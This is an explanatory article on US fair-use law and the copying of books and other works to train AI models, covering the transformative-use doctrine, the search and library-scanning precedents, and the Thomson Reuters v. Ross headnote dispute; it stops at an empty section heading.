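# Transformative use and AI training data: what US copyright rulings allow frontier labs to copy

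## How US copyright law judges copying by machines

Companies build large language models, which are programs that predict the next word of a text, by running very large collections of writing through computers. For one model in 2022, Google researchers used more than 2 billion documents, including 4 million books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Copyright covers much of this kind of material, and developers often take it without asking. The legal question is which of the copies they make need the owner's permission. By the spring of 2026, nearly one hundred lawsuits over generative AI were under way in the United States, most of them about training, according to Bruni's *Training on Trial*.

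Judges apply a doctrine called fair use, under which some unlicensed copying does not infringe. They weigh four factors and have no formula for combining them. Since the 1990s, much of the argument has been about whether a use is "transformative", which roughly means that the copier uses the work for a new purpose.

### What an owner controls

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives copyright owners several exclusive rights. The most important here is the right to reproduce the work in copies; others cover adaptations, distribution and public performance. An owner who sues has to prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The owner doesn't have to prove that the defendant sold or published anything, so a copy on a private server counts.

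Copyright protects only an author's expression. Section 102 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", and the House committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act explained that others may use the ideas and information a work reveals. A historian can take every date and theory from another historian's book, provided the sentences are new.

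A person can learn from a book without copying it, but a program has to load a copy before it can process the text. A developer who wants only the parts of a book that copyright doesn't protect (its facts, its grammar, the way its arguments run) therefore still has to copy the protected sentences.

Courts faced the same problem in earlier software disputes. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn what a game needed to run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright doesn't protect. AI companies rely on this ruling. Adobe told the Copyright Office that training likewise copies works to get at their unprotected content, such as how many fingers a hand has. The Motion Picture Association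 replied that none of the precedents AI developers cite involved copying expressive works wholesale to build something that generates expressive works. That reply has force, because anyone can learn a novel's ideas by reading it, while Accolade had to copy Sega's code to learn the ideas in it.

### The four factors

Judges invented fair use, and Congress wrote it into the 1976 Act as section 107, under the heading *Limitations on exclusive rights* in the U.S. Code. The House committee called it "an equitable rule of reason" and declined to freeze it "during a period of rapid technological change". The section opens with examples of fair purposes, including criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then requires courts to consider four factors:

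1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Arguments about transformative use belong here.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying a novel is harder to excuse than copying a table of facts, and copying an unpublished work is harder to excuse than copying a published one.
3. The amount and substantiality of what the copier took, measured against the whole work.
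4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The defendant carries the burden of proving fair use. The nature of the work counts against an AI developer when the plaintiffs are novelists or songwriters, and so does the amount taken, because training normally uses entire works. Neither factor decides a case. The Supreme Court has held that the permissible amount varies with the purpose, and the Copyright Office's view, according to *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026), is that copying whole works may be acceptable if the purpose is transformative and effective guardrails keep protected text out of the model's output. Purpose and market effect therefore matter most. On market effect, the Copyright Office considered lost sales, lost licence fees and market dilution, a contested theory that AI output harms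 authors by competing with their books even when it copies none of their sentences.

### How "transformative" entered the test

The word "transformative" does not appear in section 107. Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York, proposed it in a 1990 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Toward a Fair Use Standard". Leval argued that, under the purpose factor, courts should consider whether the copying is justified by adding something the original did not supply. In his view, a writer has a strong justification for using quoted matter as raw material for "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings", and a weak one for merely repackaging the original.

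Four years later the Supreme Court made this the law in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's unlicensed commercial parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something, "with a further purpose or different character" (quoted in Lunney, 2025). It said that the more transformative a work is, the less other considerations count, including commercial motive. It also tied purpose to the market factor, since a use with a different purpose is less likely to take the original's customers.

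Courts that found a use transformative have usually also found it fair. The law professor Barton Beebe examined fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005. All 13 appeals court opinions that found a use transformative also found it fair, as did 27 of 29 trial court opinions. These counts don't establish whether the transformative finding led to the result or whether judges decided the result first and then called the use transformative. In 2018, however, the Second Circuit, the appeals court covering New York, called a searchable service of television clips "at least somewhat transformative" but still ruled that it was not fair use.

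The Supreme Court's next major ruling on the subject, *Google v. Oracle* (2021), also concerned software. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java programming platform so that programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. The Court held this transformative because it furthered the development of computer programs, even though Google had copied the lines exactly and used them for the same function. AI developers read the ruling as protecting copying that makes a new technology possible. But the ruling is limited, because the lines were functional and made up a small fraction of the platform, whereas a language model's developer copies entire novels.

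*Warhol*, decided two years later, instead favored the copyright holder. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, for a single use as the basis of an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made 15 more works from the photograph. After Prince's death in 2016, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for $10,000. Goldsmith received nothing, according to Stanford University's summary of the case (2023).

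In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith. It ruled only on that factor, and two parts of its reasoning now recur in the AI cases.

A court must look at the specific use in dispute. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, the Supreme Court judged only the licence to Condé Nast and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that showing the same image in a nonprofit museum might well be fair. The same copying can therefore be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another.

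The Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision addressed what counts as a different purpose. Warhol's print of Prince, based on a photograph, had a new look and arguably a new meaning, which many lawyers would previously have thought enough. The majority found that the photograph and the print, when offered to magazines, served "substantially the same purpose" because both illustrated stories about Prince. Where purposes match and the use is commercial, the copier needs some independent justification, such as commenting on the original work. The Court reasoned that copyright owners have the exclusive right to adapt their works, and that this right would be worth little if new expression were enough to justify copying, since adaptations such as films of novels always add it.

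Lawyers disagree about how much this changed fair use. *Chapter 12* of CALI's online casebook says the 2021 and 2023 rulings together shifted it "somewhat", while *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (Ochoa, 2023) is much more critical.

Under *Warhol*, the dispute over AI training depends on how the use is described. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that training uses works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, a purpose unrelated to why they were written. Publishers and artists point to the finished product, which generates articles and pictures for people who used to buy theirs. Both descriptions are accurate, and Bruni argues that this is why AI training strains the doctrine. In earlier cases a transformative use was more likely to serve a separate market, but a model can have a new purpose in training and still compete with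 the works it trained on.

### Where a developer makes copies

*Warhol* requires a court to identify the use, so this section follows a book through the training process. Most of the detail comes from the Copyright Office's 2025 report, which is a pre-publication version and does not bind any court.

Developers collect training data by scraping websites, downloading archives such as Common Crawl (more than 250 billion web pages), and licensing some material. Some have also used shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books. The Pile, a public dataset used to train a number of language models, combines 22 collections, including Books3, which holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Each download is a reproduction. When developers call material "publicly available", this means only that it is on the internet.

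After collecting training data, engineers move the files between machines, change their format, filter out junk and merge the rest. Each step makes more copies, and the Pile dataset contains several copies of many documents. Cleaning can also remove an author's name or a copyright notice, which may violate a separate provision, section 1202. Some developers delete the data after training, but deletion does not undo the copying, and major developers often keep their datasets for later projects, according to press reports.

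Converting a text to tokens still makes a copy of it. A neural network works on numbers, so software replaces each word, piece of a word or punctuation mark with a number from a fixed list. The House committee wrote in 1976 that it makes no difference whether a work takes the form of "words, numbers, notes, sounds, pictures", so long as people can perceive it directly or through a machine. Tokenized text meets that test because software can turn the numbers back into text.

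**Training.** The developer copies the dataset again, to fast storage, and feeds it to the model in batches. Given "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The training software compares these with the actual next token, "foolishness", and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more likely. The software repeats this across the whole dataset.

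Each batch of training data stays in memory only briefly, and a copy infringes only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". The Ninth Circuit held in 1993 that loading a program into memory long enough to diagnose a fault was copying, while the Second Circuit held in 2008 that buffering television for 1.2 seconds was not. A developer gains little by showing that its in-memory copies are too brief to infringe, because it has already made lasting copies.

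It is harder to judge whether a model's weights themselves infringe copyright. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge dismissed as "nonsensical" the claim that Meta's models were infringing adaptations. The complaint did not allege that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge allowed a similar claim against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished image model, because the artists had alleged that the model contained protected elements of their work. The Copyright Office thinks the difference is memorisation, meaning that a model retains training text closely enough for someone to extract it. If a model has memorised substantial protected expression, copying its weights copies the work, so people who download the model are exposed to infringement claims as well as its developer. One version of Meta's Llama 3 had over 6 million downloads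 in a single month.

A model sometimes prints text nearly identical to a news story or draws a recognisable film still. The US Copyright Office considers such output likely to infringe. Many products also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from a stored database or a live search and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Retrieval makes new copies, and their purpose is closer to the original's than that of training copies, since a summary of this morning's article may save the user from reading it.

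The Copyright Office concluded that uses of copyrighted works at different stages of AI development need separate consideration, and that further training of a finished model may deserve a different answer from the initial run. It also warned against looking at any stage in isolation, because people rarely compile a dataset for its own sake. The music company Rightsify had argued that only the end product's purpose matters. A judge will tend to see analysis when looking at the training run and a commercial competitor when looking at the end product. Separating the stages can also lead to a mixed result. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge found that the training was fair use but refused to excuse a permanent library of pirated books.

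### What losing costs, and whose ruling counts

An owner who wins can ask for actual damages and the infringer's profits, but proving what one book contributed to a model would be difficult. Under the U.S. Code (2025), the owner may instead choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment, and the court then awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing.

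The award attaches to the work, however many copies the defendant made of it. For a company that copied a few books this is a modest sum. For a developer that copied all of Books3 the arithmetic runs as follows, if every book qualified:

| Award per work | Total for 196,640 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | about $147 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | about $5.9 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | about $29.5 billion |

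Not every book would qualify for statutory damages, because owners generally have to register a work before the infringement begins. Even so, the two-hundredfold range in possible awards makes trial risky for both sides, which helps explain why Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle *Bartz*.

Most of the AI decisions so far came at summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Fair use cases suit this procedure fairly well because the parties often agree on what the developer copied, and the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* that whether the established facts amount to fair use is a question of law for judges. But such a ruling depends heavily on the evidence the plaintiffs in that case gathered, so a later plaintiff with better evidence of lost sales could get a different ruling on what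 looks like the same question.

Later plaintiffs can also argue fair use afresh unless an appeals court has ruled on it. A decision by a district court, the federal trial court, doesn't bind any other judge, even in the same district. Two judges of the Northern District of California ruled on training with books within days of each other in June 2025. They agreed that the training was transformative but disagreed about pirated copies and market dilution. An appeals court's decision binds only the trial courts in its own circuit. For example, federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must follow a Third Circuit decision, while those in California and New York can consider it but don't have to follow it. Only the Supreme Court, or Congress by changing the statute, can settle the question nationally.

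Where an AI company is sued therefore matters a good deal. Trial judges in San Francisco must follow Ninth Circuit precedent, including *Sega*. The lawsuits that authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI are in Manhattan, under the Second Circuit, where Leval later became an appeals judge. Dunning and Bepko expect two of his opinions to guide the court there: a 2025 decision that treats market harm chiefly as substitution, and the 2015 ruling that allowed Google to scan millions of library books.

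## Search engines and library scanning

Before Judge Leval's 2015 opinion on Google's library scans, US courts had spent more than twenty years deciding cases about companies that copied entire works and showed the public little or nothing of them. The works included game code, photographs and student essays, and the copiers won the leading cases. A television monitoring service that played ten-minute clips and a website that lent out scanned books later lost. AI developers say training a model resembles the uses the courts allowed.

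### Code, photographs and student essays

The Ninth Circuit excused Accolade's copying of Sega's code in 1992 and Connectix's copying of Sony's software in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), even though each was a competitor of the company it copied. In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit said that a competitor may copy a program to analyse it and find out how it works, which is called reverse engineering.

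Search engines raised a further difficulty because they show copied material to users. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit considered an image search engine that displayed thumbnails, which are small, low-resolution copies of photographs. The court found fair use, and it did so again for the thumbnails in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007). The thumbnails directed users to the websites holding the original photographs and were too low in resolution to replace them. Copying whole images did not count against Arriba, because copying only part of each would have made the pictures harder to identify and the search engine less useful.

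In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a company made complete electronic copies of student papers for use with software that detects plagiarism. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, held that this use was transformative even though the company had not altered the papers.

The essays and thumbnails qualified as transformative because the copier used them for a purpose the originals did not serve, even though they added no new expression. *Campbell* could be read as a rule about adding new expression, since 2 Live Crew had rewritten Roy Orbison's song. The essay and thumbnail rulings are less vulnerable to *Warhol* than rulings that excused an artist for giving a picture a new look, because the Supreme Court objected in *Warhol* that the print and the photograph served the same purpose.

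### HathiTrust: searching ten million books

In 2004 several research universities, including Michigan, Cornell and the University of California at Berkeley, began letting Google scan the books in their libraries. In 2008 thirteen universities announced plans to pool the digital copies in a shared archive called HathiTrust. By 2014 it had 80 member institutions and held more than ten million works. Twenty authors and authors' associations sued, and the Second Circuit examined three uses of the archive separately.

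The archive's search tool let anyone search for a word and see which pages of which books contained it, and how many times, without displaying any of the text. Judge Barrington Parker, who wrote the opinion, called this a "quintessentially transformative use". A list of page numbers bears almost no resemblance to a page of a book, and the court saw no evidence that authors write to make their books searchable.

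The trial judge had ruled for the libraries partly because he thought the archive was an "invaluable" contribution to knowledge. The appeals court agreed with the result but held that usefulness does not make a use transformative. The use must serve a new function and must not substitute for the original. *HathiTrust* therefore gives little support to the argument that AI training is defensible because the resulting products are beneficial.

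The court accepted the copying of entire books because full-text search requires the whole text. The authors also objected that HathiTrust kept four copies of each book, one on a server in Michigan, one on a server in Indiana, and two on backup tapes. The court found all four reasonable for balancing web traffic and recovering from a disaster.

On market harm, the authors argued that each searchable copy cost them a chance to sell a licence for search. Judge Parker answered that the fourth factor covers only harm that arises because the new use substitutes for the original. He gave the comparison of a hostile book review, which may quote the book and ruin its sales without giving the author a claim. Lost licence fees therefore did not count, because a search tool is not a substitute for the books. This reasoning is very favourable to copiers, because a finding that the use is transformative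 comes close to deciding the market factor as well. The authors had also conceded that they could not identify any specific, quantifiable loss.

The authors also feared that hackers would steal the archive and give the books away. The libraries described their security measures, which included locked racks to which nine people held keys, biometric sensors, firewalls, and encrypted tapes disconnected from the internet. The authors offered almost nothing in reply, and the court saw no basis for expecting a breach.

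The Second Circuit also found fair use in the archive's service for blind readers and others who cannot use print, though it disagreed with the trial judge that the service was transformative. Patrons who had an expert certify their disability could get the full text, read aloud by software or magnified. Michigan was the only member offering this at the time. The court reasoned that authors write books for people to read or listen to, and the service let more people do that. An unauthorised translation also brings a book to people who could not otherwise read it, but that does not make it transformative.

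The court nevertheless held that this access was fair use. The House committee behind the 1976 Act had named copying for blind people as an example of fair use, and the Supreme Court had repeated the point in 1984. Congress had since passed two laws supporting access for disabled people. There was also hardly any market to harm. Blind readers could borrow a few hundred thousand accessible titles, compared with the ten million volumes in HathiTrust, and authors commonly gave up royalties on editions for the blind. A defendant can therefore win without a transformative use, but HathiTrust needed both a clear signal from Congress and the near absence of a market to do so.

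HathiTrust also proposed to let libraries print a replacement when their own copy was lost or stolen and they could not buy another at a fair price. The court did not decide whether that was lawful. It sent the question back to the district court because the record did not show that any plaintiff held the copyright in a book the libraries might need to replace.

### Google Books

Google had kept its own copy of every scan, and authors had been suing over those copies since September 2005. The two sides agreed to a settlement that would have paid rightsholders and let Google use the scans much more widely, but the trial judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to authors who had not taken part in the negotiations. He ruled for Google on fair use in 2013, and the authors appealed.

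Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. For each book, it made page images, extracted the text and built an index. A user who entered a word got a list of the books containing it, the number of times it appeared in each, and up to three short passages called snippets. Google showed no advertising on these pages and took no payment when a user followed a link to buy a book. It also offered a tool called ngrams, which charts how often people have used a word or phrase over the centuries.

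In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), Judge Leval of the Second Circuit wrote that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He ruled separately on search, snippets and the libraries' copies because each gave someone access to different material.

Leval's analysis of the search function followed *HathiTrust*. He described its purpose as "highly transformative", since the copies let people learn things about books that they could not have learned in lifetimes of reading. Copying whole books was "literally necessary", because a tool that held only part of a book could not reliably show whether a word appeared in it. Unlike HathiTrust, Google was a company, and the plaintiffs argued that it used book search to strengthen its hold on internet search. Leval replied that newspapers, reviewers and parodists also work for profit, and that Google's profit motive did not outweigh a convincing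 new purpose where the product did not compete significantly with the books.

**Snippets.** Here Google did show the authors' words, so the court had to decide how much was too much. Leval first explained why showing any text helped. Someone researching Einstein's theories might find a book that uses the name 39 times, and a snippet could reveal that Einstein is the author's cat. Then he went through the limits that Google had built in:

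| Limit | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Size | Showed an eighth of a page, usually three lines |
| Number | Showed at most three snippets per book for a search term, and one per page |
| Repeated searches | Returned the same snippets for the same term, whatever computer the user tried |
| Permanent blocks | Withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, about 22% of the text |
| Excluded books | Showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, or from any book whose owner asked |

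To test these limits, the authors' lawyers paid researchers to run searches on the plaintiffs' books for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of any book, and the text they did recover was mostly out of sequence. Leval thought the order mattered as much as the percentage, since all the words of a book listed alphabetically would be a poor substitute for it. He added that a tool yielding a coherent block of 16% would raise "a very different question".

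Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never open the book. But the biographer's copyright doesn't cover that fact, only the sentences around it. Losing some sales was also not enough without a meaningful effect on the market, and Leval pointed out that paying someone to collect scattered fragments would cost more than buying the book.

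The authors also said that Google had taken over a market for licensed search and display. Leval found that the licences they relied on, including Amazon's Search Inside the Book, let readers see substantial portions of a book. Google's tool mainly gave information about the book, and copyright does not give authors an exclusive right to supply that. If Google had opened its scans to the public, he wrote, the authors' claim "would be strong".

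Google let each library download digital copies of the books it had submitted, and libraries took at least 2.7 million of them. These were complete, readable files, so the reasoning that justified search did not automatically cover them. Leval held that a library could lawfully have scanned its own books to make them searchable, and that hiring Google to do the scanning made no difference. The contracts required the libraries to obey copyright law and to keep the files from the public. If a library broke those terms, the authors could sue it, and perhaps Google as well if Google had known of the breach or encouraged it. The court found the risk of such a breach speculative on the evidence before it.

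When the Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case, it argued that Google had used copies of books to pay the libraries. The complaint has some merit, since Google got access to millions of volumes and the libraries got free scans in return. But the Court declined to hear the appeal.

Google won partly because of how it had designed its product. Leval said more than once that he was approving snippet view as it then worked. He also agreed in theory with the plaintiffs that a copier with a good purpose could lose its defence by leaving the files where hackers could reach them. Google kept its defence because it stored the scans on computers isolated from the public internet, and the plaintiffs' own security expert had praised its systems.

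### Television clips and borrowed books

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and turned the captions into a searchable database. For about $500 a month, a business, government agency or newsroom could search for a term and watch clips in which someone had said it. Clips could run up to ten minutes, and subscribers could watch as many as they liked and save, download or email them. Fox News sued over nineteen programmes.

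In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, so the Second Circuit did not decide whether it was lawful, and TVEyes could keep offering it. The dispute was over letting clients watch clips of the broadcasts. Judge Dennis Jacobs, writing for the majority, considered the clips somewhat transformative because they let a client find the relevant few minutes without watching a month of broadcasts. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that people may record television at home to watch later, which he read as approving technology that delivers content more efficiently.

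That gave TVEyes only a slight advantage. It played Fox's programmes unaltered, and its clients watched them for the same reason as other viewers, to learn the news. TVEyes argued that its clients were doing research. The court answered that almost any copying could qualify on that basis, and cited its 1994 *Texaco* ruling against a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles.

The amount shown weighed heavily against TVEyes. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip usually contained everything Fox had to say on a subject. Google's snippets, by contrast, had shown almost no continuous text. On the market factor, the court reasoned that TVEyes's success proved clients would pay well for searchable clips, so Fox had lost the fees that TVEyes or a similar service should have paid. It did not matter that TVEyes had asked for a licence and failed to get one.

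This treatment of licence fees is in slight tension with *HathiTrust*, where the same court had disregarded them. The two decisions can be reconciled because HathiTrust gave its users page numbers, which no author has a right to license, while TVEyes gave its subscribers the broadcasts. Even so, judges have to decide whether a use needs permission before they can count the missing fee as a loss, so the fee adds little to the argument by itself.

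District Judge Lewis Kaplan, sitting with the appeals judges, agreed that TVEyes should lose but doubted that the clips were transformative. He compared the search function to finding fish and the watch function to laying them, unchanged, on the fishmonger's ice. He also quoted a leading treatise on judges' habit of writing "transformative" when they mean "fair", which makes the word meaningless.

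The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, went further than TVEyes and gave readers entire books. It scanned print copies, put the originals in storage and lent the scans free for up to fourteen days. It normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries held in print, a practice it called controlled digital lending. From March to June 2020, while schools and libraries were closed, it dropped that limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. Its collection included 3.2 million copyrighted books, and its users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

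Four large publishers sued the Internet Archive over its scans of 127 titles, including *The Catcher in the Rye* and *The Bell Jar*, all of which they also sold as e-books. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit found that the scans served the same purpose as the books, which was reading. Converting print to an e-book changes the format, and the right to make that change belongs to the copyright owner. The court quoted Leval's aside about opening Google's scans to the public and found that the Archive had opened its own scans in that way.

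The Archive's best argument, taken directly from *TVEyes*, was that it delivered each book only to a person entitled to borrow the physical copy, and did so more efficiently than the post. The court replied that the publishers' own e-books already offered the same convenience, whereas the makers of home video recorders could not have bought it from a broadcaster in 1984. More than 93% of American public libraries lent e-books, on paid licences that often expired after two years or 26 loans. The Archive had pitched its service to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!", which probably hurt its case.

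The lending limit made no difference to the first factor, since one reader at a time still got a substitute for the publisher's book. The court closed by warning that a ruling for the Archive would permit copying on a scale that deprives creators of payment and weakens the incentive to write, as quoted in infoDOCKET's *Appellate Court Affirms District Court Ruling in Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Archive did not seek a rehearing by the full court or review by the Supreme Court, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*. The Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, had filed a brief supporting the publishers.

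### Where the line falls

The defendants in these cases all copied whole works, and whether they won depended on what users received. They won when users got information about a work (a page number, a plagiarism report) or a piece too small or too blurred to replace it, and lost when users got something that substituted for the original. Leval made this point in discussing the third factor, writing that the amount made accessible to the public matters more than the amount copied in the process.

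HathiTrust's service for print-disabled readers is an exception because it gave them whole books to read. However, publishers were not selling those readers accessible copies, whereas the Internet Archive's borrowers could have read the same 127 books as licensed e-books.

The cases set no numerical limit on how much of a work a service may show. Courts accepted scattered snippets adding up to less than 16% of a book but rejected ten continuous minutes of news, and Leval declined to say whether a continuous 16% would have been acceptable. The books in *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* came from libraries that owned them, so neither ruling deals with copies from pirate sites. Both rulings also rest on evidence about a particular product, including its security, and a later defendant would have to match that evidence.

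### Is training a kind of indexing?

Matthew Sag, a legal scholar at Emory University, has argued since 2009 that the search and scanning cases share one principle, usually called non-expressive use, which covers copying a work to analyse it without showing its expression to a new audience. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in support of neither side, Sag (2026) told the court hearing the OpenAI cases that such copying does not take the original's place and is fair use unless it causes some significant market harm. In his view, the two California judges who found training with books to be fair use in 2025 applied a rule that had guided courts for two decades.

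Under this theory, copyright gives authors control over who receives their expression. When a developer trains a language model, the books sit on the developer's machines, as they did on HathiTrust's, and no person reads them there. The training software uses the text to adjust the model's weights. This process is related to Google's counting of word frequencies for its ngrams tool, though far more complex, and Leval treated that counting as part of Google's transformative purpose. The public receives new sentences from the model. If those sentences don't repeat an author's own, her expression has not reached a new audience, so she has lost nothing that copyright gave her.

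The last step depends on the facts. If a model will print long passages of a novel on request, it gives its users what TVEyes gave its subscribers. Sag argues that courts should measure transformativeness by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. *Google Books* supports both sides of that dispute. Leval considered how much text hired researchers could extract over several weeks, so deliberate attempts to extract text from a product are relevant evidence. But he also asked whether any sensible reader would go to such trouble when the book was cheap, which favours a developer whose model reproduces its training text only after laborious prompting.

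The Copyright Alliance filed a brief opposing OpenAI in the same litigation. It argues that training has no transformative purpose, that the rulings on Google Books, image search and reverse engineering are distinguishable, and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older decisions OpenAI relies on. It also stresses that fair use depends on the facts of each case, so earlier rulings can guide a judge without dictating the result.

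The most obvious difference is that an index points readers to a work, while a language model produces text they can read in its place. A Google Books search returns titles, sometimes with a link to a shop or the name of a library that has the book. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the causes of the First World War may get a good answer and never learn which historians' books helped to train the model. Leval's opinion strongly supports this distinction. He justified Google's copying by the information it provided about the originals, and he said that a person who copies to make a point unrelated to the original needs some other justification. A developer that trains a model on novels to get fluent prose isn't trying to provide information about those novels.

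Taken too far, though, this objection would rule out uses that courts have approved. Plagiarism software doesn't send readers to the student essays it stores for comparison. Accolade copied Sega's code to make its own games, a use very different from indexing. *Sega* may therefore be a better precedent for AI developers than *Google Books*, since the court allowed a company to learn from a rival's product and then sell a new one.

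*Sega* is a limited precedent because Accolade wanted only the unprotected parts of the program. Whether AI developers want only the unprotected parts of a novel is disputed. Copyright owners say that a model also takes value from the quality of the writing, and that this is why developers want good books as well as tables of data. Sag dismisses claims that models "absorb" expressive value as vague, and he has a point, because a writer who reads a lot of Dickens also absorbs something and owes Dickens's publisher nothing for it. But a human reader does not normally have to make a copy first, so the comparison does not excuse the copying on its own.

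A chatbot that uses retrieval looks much less like an index than training does, and its developer is close to TVEyes's position. But TVEyes played Fox's footage unaltered, while a summary in new words may pass on only the facts, as the snippet about Roosevelt's polio did. A court would have to look at how much of the source article's wording the answer repeats.

The scanning and lending cases also did not raise the question of market dilution. TVEyes and the Internet Archive competed with copyright owners by distributing the owners' own works. Under *HathiTrust*, harm counts only if the new use substitutes for the original. Judge Parker was thinking of a tool that nobody could read instead of a book, so he had no reason to consider one that writes another book on the same subject.

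## Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence: headnotes copied to train a rival

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, and held that Ross Intelligence's copying was not fair use. Ross, a start-up, had trained a search engine to find relevant passages in judicial opinions. Search engines had done best in the earlier cases, and Ross's users saw none of the material it had copied. But Ross had used Thomson Reuters' work for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters did, and was trying to win its customers.

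The competitor was Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research subscription service Westlaw. Copyright doesn't cover the court decisions on Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters adds headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. They appear above the text, and each links to the passage it summarizes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the rules that Westlaw's editors follow. They keep each headnote to 800 characters where they can and generally stay close to the court's language, but they must add enough context for a reader who hasn't seen the decision.

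### From headnote to training example

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to solve an industry's data problem with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain language instead of building a keyword search. Ross had about ten million judicial opinions for its program to search, but it lacked examples of legal questions matched with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

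Ross then bought the examples from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor, Morae Global. The work went roughly like this:

1. A lawyer wrote a legal question. For thousands of the questions the lawyers worked from Westlaw headnotes, following a LegalEase guide that told them how to do it and warned them not to just paste the headnote in.
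2. The lawyer attached four to six passages from judicial opinions.
3. The lawyer graded each passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant", according to how fully it answered the question. Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade. The "great" one was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross converted the memos into a form the program could process. It used 80% of them for the initial training and kept 20% to check the results.

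The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, trial judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) made up an example based on *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court's leading decision on originality. His headnote defines originality as independent creation plus "some minimal degree of creativity". His memo question starts with "Does" and uses the same words in nearly the same order. The Supreme Court's sentence is longer and includes an aside about copying from other works, which the headnote and question omit. A memo built on that question might have graded the *Feist* passage "great", a passage about registering copyrights "topical", and a passage about a boundary dispute "irrelevant".

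The program used thousands of such examples to learn patterns in how responsive passages relate to questions. When a customer typed a question, it looked for passages that fitted those patterns and displayed them word for word. The passages came from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. The program was not generative, meaning it wrote no text of its own.

The memos therefore gave Ross the wording of the headnotes and, in many cases, Westlaw's judgment about which passage supports which point of law. That judgment was probably more useful to a company building a search engine, but the infringement ruling concerned the wording.

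### Why 2,243 headnotes

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing its copyright in 21,787 headnotes, its editors' work on 500 decisions, and the Key Number System, which Westlaw uses to sort decisions by topic. Bibas ruled on far fewer headnotes because he was deciding without a trial and could find infringement only where no reasonable jury would disagree.

That was difficult to show, since the editors follow the courts' language. If a memo question resembles a headnote and the headnote resembles the decision, the lawyer may have taken the question from the decision, which anyone may copy. Bibas needed examples where the question matched the headnote but not the decision. Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had identified 2,830 of them. Bibas compared the texts one by one and agreed on 2,243. He left another 5,367 for a jury because Thomson Reuters's argument about them was flawed.

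The 2,243 headnotes are therefore the ones with the clearest proof of copying. Ross said it used about 25,000 headnotes in total, out of 28 million, according to the legal news service Law360. Even for the 2,243, Bibas left a jury to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired.

### A judge reverses himself

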